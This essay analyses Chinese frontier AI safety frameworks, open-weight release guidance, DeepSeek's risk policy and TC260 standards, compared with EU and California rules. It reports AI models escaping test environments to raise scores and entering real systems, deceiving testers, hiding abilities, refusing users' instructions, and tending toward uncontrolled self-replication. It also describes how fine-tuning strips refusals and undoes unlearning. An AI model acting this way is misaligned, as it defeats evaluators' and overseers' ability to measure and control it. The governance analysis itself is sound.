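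Moonshot AI released a model of that size, Kimi K3, with open weights on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for one kind of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The next day, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Version 2.0 of the framework came out the same month.

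In June, Axios reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported on an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models in capability and far behind them in safety. Weak refusals make an open model more dangerous mainly in the hands of ordinary users who never modify it, since a determined attacker would have removed strong refusals anyway.

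A guideline telling Chinese developers to stop publishing weights would have had little chance of adoption. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), found that government support had contributed substantially to the development of China's open-weight models but was not guaranteed to continue. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, from Tech Policy Press, concluded that officials in Beijing had found the risks of publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 tolerable.

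There are also good reasons to publish weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and a hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to another company. Although open weights make mitigation harder, they make the framework's risk analysis stage easier. Researchers at the laboratory could reach proprietary models only through public interfaces, but anyone can examine the inside of an open-weight model.

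### A fourth dimension and lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues wrote their guide for Concordia AI and Z.AI, and it does not carry the laboratory's name or authority. It adapts each of the framework's six stages to open-weight models, but covers only those whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of the strongest models. Z.AI has a commercial interest in rules that allow it to keep publishing its models, although a developer is well placed to know which rules are workable.

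The guide's first change is to add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, to the E-T-C analysis of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. Tse and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harms that AI causes. It includes, for example, good computer security, public education about misinformation, and mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. A release crosses the threshold when the danger determined by the first three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb. The same model might therefore be acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another.

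This approach makes sense for a model that nobody can recall. If the developer can't control the attacker, the defences of the likely victims matter more. Open weights can also improve those defences, because a hospital's security staff, for example, can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. Tse and colleagues accept that this lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers gain new abilities.

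But they refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", and a published model has no single receiving society. Suppose all DNA suppliers in one country screen orders for dangerous sequences, and suppliers in a second country don't. An attacker in the first country can download the model and order the DNA from abroad, so the developer would have to judge the release by the weakest defences an attacker could reach. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement without a separate test for each dimension, so a developer that wants to release a model could also be too optimistic about other people's defences.

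The second change lowers the triggers for action. A developer normally assesses the model it is about to release. Tse and colleagues tell the developer of an open-weight model to assess the most dangerous version that someone with plenty of money and skill could make from it. The developer's own staff therefore have to attack the model by removing its refusals and training it for harmful tasks.

Suppose the imaginary company, with its twenty simulated networks, threshold of fifteen and alarm at eleven, has a new model that breaks into nine. If the company only sells access, it can carry on as normal. But when its security staff fine-tune a copy for hacking, the copy breaks into fourteen. Anyone who downloaded the model could do the same, so for an open release the company has to treat fourteen as the real score. If the gap of five stayed constant, the company could get the same result by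 lowering its alarm for ordinary scores from eleven to six. However, Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between models with safeguards and models with their safeguards removed widens as models get larger, so an alarm set for one model may be too high for a larger one.

The same approach would improve the companion report's chemistry score. Under that score, a model that knows 80 per cent of the dangerous answers can stay just on the safe side of the yellow line by always refusing. If the developer leaves out refusals, which an attacker can remove, the model scores 20 on the three knowledge tests. That is clearly on the unsafe side of the yellow line, which is 32.2 when calculated in the same way from the companion report's figures for experts.

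Tse and colleagues write that thresholds for open-weight models "may need to sit lower" and that developers might raise them again as the community finds ways to make models safer. They don't say how much lower the thresholds should be in general, so two careful developers could apply this advice to the same model and disagree about whether to release it.

They also want developers to compare a new model with those already available. A model stronger than the best proprietary ones needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them needs standard tests, and one far below them needs only light checks. This saves effort, but an open model that merely matches a proprietary one can still give attackers something new, because it lacks the proprietary model's filters and its developer can't close accounts. Tse and colleagues also accept that small increases in risk can add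 up over successive releases, and they ask developers to review the total periodically.

### What replaces recall

Tse and colleagues move most of the work to before publication and redefine each zone. They don't propose a way to withdraw a published model.

| Zone | Decision for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, if even versions without safeguards would be acceptably safe |
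| Yellow | Release in stages or restrict access, for example to approved researchers or through the developer's own service |
| Red | Suspend the release; if the weights are already public, rely on responses by others |

The green-zone rule is strict because it requires the developer to accept the consequences of the worst models derived from the original. The yellow-zone rule gives the developer time, and Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example. In August 2026, Z.AI announced that it was giving the model to vetted security partners first, that it would then offer wider access through its own service, and that it would publish the full weights only once safety evaluations were complete.

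Staged release is useful because each stage except the last is reversible. If the security partners find that GLM-5.3 is dangerously good at hacking, Z.AI can stop there. Once it publishes the weights, it has no more control than a developer that published them on the first day. The method's value therefore depends on whether the developer would really stop. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a related criticism of developers who judge open releases by their own internal frameworks, without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba later published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations, so outsiders could only take their word that the models were safe.

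Tse and colleagues most trust a safeguard that comes even earlier: removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and nobody can restore it by removing refusals. They cite studies in which models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models that developers had corrected afterwards, and did just as well on unrelated tasks. Researchers have undone methods that make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

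Filtering works best against dangers that depend on specific knowledge, such as recipes for nerve agents. It does less against cyberattacks, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software has much of what it needs to attack it. An attacker can also give the model the missing information in a document. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this second limit and recommend several layers of protection. Some of the other layers are still experimental, including methods that let a developer leave dangerous abilities out of a published model and encryption that lets only authorised users run one.

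Once a model is published, the guide relies mainly on other people. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can check who downloads a model and watch for dangerous modified copies. Developers can look for patterns of abuse on their own paid services and assume that people misuse downloaded copies in similar ways. They can also share warnings about incidents and hide identifying marks in the weights to help trace copies, though a skilled attacker can remove the marks. But platforms don't reliably carry a model's usage restrictions over to modified versions, and Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when one of those versions does harm.

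Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make them worse. This is questionable for self-replication. A proprietary model trying to copy itself to another machine would first have to obtain its own weights, which the developer guards, while an open-weight model, or an agent running on one, could simply download them. The laboratory's finding that small amounts of flawed data make models dishonest is another reason for doubt, since publishing the weights lets thousands of people fine-tune a model on data that the developer never sees. Tse and colleagues promise to add these risks if evidence emerges, and they keep version 2.0's red lines for loss of control in the meantime.

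The guide answers the objection well for developers who have not yet published, because it tells them to test the stripped model and gives them alternatives to full release. But it asks them to keep yellow-zone models under the kind of control that proprietary developers have, which means those models wouldn't be openly available, at least for a time. If developers publish the weights anyway, the original objection applies in full. If a model turns out to be dangerous a month after publication, the developer can ask platforms to remove their copies and can warn the likely targets, but anyone who has already downloaded the model still has it.

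## Whether the framework binds anyone

The framework and the guide that adapts it for open-weight models are both advice, so a developer that has adopted neither breaks no promise by ignoring them. The framework could still gain force if a regulator wrote it into a rule, if the laboratory or a company promised to follow it, or if the people who draft China's AI standards borrowed from it.

### Chinese law

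Concordia AI quotes the laboratory as saying that Version 1.0 "serves as a guideline" for developers. The laboratory is a research institute and Concordia AI is a social enterprise, so neither can make law. There is no sign that any Chinese regulator has adopted the text, cited it in a rule or told developers to use it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, does have binding rules for generative AI and can delay a product's launch. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished those rules, and released a number of major products after they took effect that August.

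China's AI rules mainly cover services that the public can use. In 2025 a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry specialists, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained in *Science* that Chinese regulation concentrates on companies that provide AI services, and exempts research and the open-sourcing of models. They thought this was good for innovation. According to a summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they also wanted "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, because someone might misuse an open one to cause extreme harm.

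These exemptions cover much of what the framework addresses. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks by itself. If it offers the model as a public chatbot in China, it has to satisfy the CAC. If it keeps the model for research, or posts the weights for anyone to download, the rules for AI services largely don't apply, although using the model to break into a network would still be a crime. The framework's red zone has no such exemptions, but following the framework is voluntary.

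China revised its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, for the first time since the law took effect in 2017, and added an article on AI. Concordia AI concludes that the article creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. Under Article 20, which is in a chapter on support and promotion, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen the monitoring and evaluation of risks. Concordia sees the article as typical of China's approach, which is to add AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law. Experts were still producing drafts of a general AI Law in October 2026.

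Standards are a more likely source of new duties. In September 2025 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published practice guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and sort incidents into four levels of severity. Under them, companies should notify regulators of significant incidents. Concordia AI found only brief references in them to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control. The guidelines also deal with past incidents, whereas the framework covers how a developer should respond to a bad test result, before anyone is harmed.

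The rules for AI agents come closest to the framework's concerns. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse said would be the world's first, according to CNA. If the standard includes tests for self-replication or deception, developers will be legally required to test for some of the risks the framework covers, though the tests and limits could be quite different from the laboratory's.

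### The laboratory's own models

Shanghai AI Laboratory could bind itself without waiting for a regulator. On its web page about the framework, AI45Lab says it develops frameworks and evaluations "to guide safer deployment", and it recommends periodic reassessment. It does not promise there to test the laboratory's own models against the red lines or to withhold any of them.

There is no public record of the laboratory applying the framework to its own models. Its two risk reports, of July 2025 and February 2026, left those models out, so neither report places them in a zone. The nearest case is SafeWork-R1, whose developers published its safety and capability scores to test the AI-45° Law but didn't use them to place the model in a zone or to decide whether to release it.

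The laboratory may have innocent reasons for not publishing an assessment of its own models. They may be too weak to come near a yellow line, or staff may have assessed them without publishing the result. Rating its own models alongside its competitors' would also have invited suspicion. But the framework is for developers that assess their own models, and it has a green zone for models that raise no particular concern. The laboratory already has the tests, so it could publish a one-page assessment with its next model with little extra work. This would also provide the worked example that the framework still lacks.

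The laboratory may have made a vaguer promise elsewhere. Its representative helped CAICT, the state-affiliated telecoms research institute, present the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework at the 2025 World AI Conference. In that text, members of a national network of AI safety institutions launch the commitments and accept them as their "code of conduct". If the laboratory is one of those members, as its part in the launch suggests, it has agreed to measures such as setting up a safety team and testing models before release. The commitments don't mention zones or red lines.

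### What Chinese companies have signed

No company has publicly signed the framework, and neither partner has published a list of adopters. Z.AI, which wrote the open-weight guide with Concordia AI, has come closest to signing, but the guide, like the framework, is a set of recommendations.

Companies did sign the commitments that CAICT presented. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the first version in December 2024. Singer (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that its wording was similar to that of the Seoul commitments, which only one Chinese company had signed at the time. Both include promises to red-team models for severe threats, be open about what models can and can't do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety.

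By July 2025 the Chinese list had grown to 22. The newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, so adding them did little to widen coverage of the risks in the framework.

The revised text has seven commitments. Under the first, a company sets "realistic" baselines for risk, manages risk throughout a model's life and takes appropriate safety measures when it open-sources a model. Under the second, it has specialists attack each model before it is released or updated. Others cover data, infrastructure, transparency and international cooperation. The sixth commits companies to research on frontier safety and to preventing misuse "in high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI noticed that the revision removed the original's references to agents and to embodied AI, such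 as robots, and didn't define the frontier risks it added.

A signatory could keep all these promises and still release a very dangerous model. The commitments include no condition for stopping, and they don't specify how high a baseline should be, so a company could set one that its current model already meets. The framework goes further on both points, with its red lines and its rule for the red zone. The laboratory was involved in both documents, and the commitments could easily have recommended the framework as one way to set a baseline, but they don't mention it.

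CAICT planned to follow up by getting signatories to disclose what they do and by running tests. By July 2025 its website had summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about what any individual company did. An outsider would have struggled to tell from them whether a company had kept its commitments.

### DeepSeek's policy

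DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a summary of its policy on managing systemic risks from AI. The company describes the policy as an internal framework for its own models, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

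DeepSeek assesses publishing a model's weights separately from offering access through a website or programming interface, so it could decide that a model is safe enough to offer as a service but not to publish. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, both describe three tiers for publishing weights.

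| Tier | Capability in the relevant field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, tests without guardrails and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
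| L3 | At or above the frontier | Analysis showing a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, an internal written record and committee approval |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to a report by the technology desk of the news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

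Unlike the framework's zones, the tiers depend on what other developers have released. Suppose that in the imaginary test with twenty simulated networks, the strongest open-weight model breaks into nine and the best proprietary model into fifteen. A new DeepSeek model that breaks into eleven is in L2, so it needs the red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that breaks into twelve, the unchanged DeepSeek model moves to L1 and needs neither.

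There is a good reason for this, since an attacker would choose the rival's model anyway. But if the strongest open-weight model is past one of DeepSeek's red lines, a slightly weaker model could also be past it and still count as L1. A strict enough safety assessment might catch that model. Under Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, a model in the red zone stays there whatever competitors do.

The tests without guardrails account for downloaded models lacking a service's filters. But they are probably less demanding than the tests in the guide by Tse and colleagues, who also want the developer's staff to retrain a copy of the model for harmful tasks. The press accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention retraining.

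An AI Technology Ethics Committee oversees DeepSeek's policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. Some members have a reason to approve releases, since product managers can lose out when a release is delayed. The written record that justifies an L3 release stays inside the company, so outsiders would see that DeepSeek had published the weights but not how it had measured the margin.

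DeepSeek can also rewrite the policy whenever it likes. Still, it has now told the public what it will do before it publishes its strongest models. If it publishes a frontier model next year without the analysis, journalists and rivals can hold that against it.

### Where DeepSeek's four risks came from

If DeepSeek based its policy on the framework, that would be a success for the framework. *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (数码风物志, 2026), a column on the Sina Finance site, reported that DeepSeek had consulted version 2.0 of the framework, among other research. But according to a notice at the end, AI generated the article from public information. The other press accounts of the policy don't mention the framework, so the claim needs confirming from DeepSeek's own text.

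Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek's list is the same if the biological and chemical categories are merged. This doesn't settle whether DeepSeek took its list from the framework, because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has nearly the same one. METR's sample company policy, which it drew mainly from the Code's third draft, has four headings: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

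The smaller details are mixed. DeepSeek and version 2.0 both leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the European list includes. But DeepSeek, like the Code, uses "systemic risk" for all four dangers. The framework uses the term for a separate category of risks, which arise when institutions fail to keep up with widespread use of AI, and it puts hacking under misuse. A company that took its vocabulary from the framework would probably not have called a cyberattack a systemic risk.

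DeepSeek may have used both texts, or a third that drew on either. The partners could also have had the European list in mind when they reduced their seven areas to five for version 2.0, a year after the EU published the final Code. Specialists consider so few dangers severe that independent drafters could arrive at much the same headings. Neither the European Code nor the framework has been established as a source for DeepSeek's list. A line in DeepSeek's policy naming its sources would be better evidence than matching headings.

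### TC260's frameworks

The laboratory's framework might also reach developers indirectly, through the AI Safety Governance Framework that TC260 publishes under the CAC's guidance. TC260's framework is also voluntary, but it is much closer to the regulator. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Standards for labelling AI-generated content, which grew out of plans to implement the first version, had already come into effect.

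TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, less than two months after version 1.0 of the laboratory's framework. Government-affiliated institutes, research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to it. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, calls it a significant upgrade of the 2024 version. Framework 2.0 added a discussion of open-source models, warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and recommended "circuit breakers" for extreme situations in which people are losing control of a system.

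Several of these concerns also appear in the laboratory's framework, but TC260 raised some of them first. The 2024 version of TC260's framework included the risk that AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and seek power. The two frameworks also differ on weapons risks, since version 1.0 of the laboratory's covers only biological and chemical weapons.

TC260 also grades risk differently from the laboratory. It considers the system's level of intelligence, what people use it for, and the scale of use, while the laboratory's E-T-C analysis considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. Intelligence is close to capability, and use overlaps with environment, but TC260 has no factor for the threat source and the laboratory has none for scale. If TC260's drafters had worked from the framework, they would probably have kept the threat source, which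 distinguishes a petty criminal from a state.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is closer in subject matter. It adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents and says that a model might deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions, which is similar to the laboratory's area of strategic deception and scheming. It also notes that people can remove the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that developers can't repair every copy.

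TC260 attributes its examples of such behaviour to industry reports. In one example, models broke out of their test environments to improve their scores and then entered real systems. That resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, and news of such incidents would be enough to explain the change. In the preface, TC260 says it built on its own versions 1.0 and 2.0, and it doesn't name the laboratory's framework.

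The framework could still have influenced these texts. TC260 consulted research institutes on all of them, and laboratory staff could have contributed ideas in meetings that have no public record. But no passage in either version clearly comes from the framework.

There is even less evidence of adoption abroad. Zhou Bowen's Tsinghua University page claims adoption by international institutions, but for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* rather than the framework itself. An institution could reuse one of the tests, or cite the results in a survey, without accepting the framework's zones or red lines. The page separately mentions citations in later research, which is very plausible for a long report on 18 well-known models.

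### The European Union and California

A company policy doesn't have to remain a mere promise. The EU and California have each given such policies legal weight, in different ways.

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way of showing that they have done so. Signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", a document describing how they manage those risks. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does. The European Commission can fine companies that fail to meet their obligations under the Act.

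California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its models, as quoted by METR. The company sets its own thresholds, but once it publishes them, it is legally required to follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't.

If a Californian company's policy says that outside experts will test any model that reaches a certain threshold, skipping the test breaks the law under SB 53 as well as the policy. If DeepSeek published an L3 model without its red-line analysis, it would break its own policy, but China has no equivalent of SB 53 that would make this an offence. A developer in Shanghai that ignored the framework wouldn't even be breaking its own policy.

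The weakness of the California approach is that a company can protect itself by promising little. It can also revise its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, and then comply with the weaker text. The EU's Code partly guards against this by setting standards for the policies themselves. METR (2025) has turned many of these standards into a sample policy that anyone may copy, with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in. Like the framework, it is a template, but European companies have a legal reason to use one.

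### Does a voluntary guideline matter?

One argument for the framework is that Chinese companies need something like it. Signatories of the Chinese commitments have promised to set risk baselines, but the commitments don't include a method for doing so. The framework has a list of dangers, a method for building threat scenarios and a response for each zone, so a company that took its promise seriously could start there. If China ever passed a law like SB 53, every large developer would need a written policy at short notice, and a Chinese template that the partners had already revised once would be valuable.

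Another argument comes from the way China makes rules. Sheehan and Singer think the authorities hope to avoid burdensome regulation by managing AI largely through technical standards and evaluations developed with leading technologists. In such a system, people who have worked out how to test for a danger can influence the rules long before those rules bind anyone. Voluntary documents have already led to binding standards in China, though the best examples come from TC260, which writes standards itself.

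The argument that the framework doesn't bind anyone starts with the red zone, where a developer is supposed to suspend its model. Most of the framework is easy to follow, since any competent company already tests its models and monitors its customers. Suspending a model is much harder, and a company that has promised nothing has every reason to decide that its model is still in the yellow zone. If the guideline fails to constrain companies when their models are most dangerous, it adds little to what careful companies would do anyway. In the framework's first year and a half, there was no public example of a company delaying a release because of it.

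A voluntary guideline might do some harm if officials treated it as proof that the industry was already dealing with severe risks, but there is little evidence that this has happened in China. The government began drafting its mandatory agent standard after both the framework and the industry commitments were available, so it evidently didn't think they were enough.

Some of the benefits also don't depend on the framework. Chinese developers can read the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, the European Code and METR's sample, which METR also published in Chinese. DeepSeek produced a detailed policy, and there is no reliable evidence that it needed the laboratory's text to do so. But the partners are Chinese, have government contacts and do their own testing, which should make officials more willing to listen to them than to an American non-profit.

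The agent standard is the best opportunity for that. Its drafters will have to define loss of control precisely enough for a company to know whether it complies, and the laboratory has worked on this problem. In 2025 its researchers divided self-replication by agents into four stages: the agent recognises that its situation calls for action, decides to copy itself, makes the copy, and checks that the copy has achieved its purpose. Over half of the 21 models they tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. A standard could require a developer to show that its agent stops before the third stage. Such a test would apply the laboratory's research to developers who had never signed the framework.
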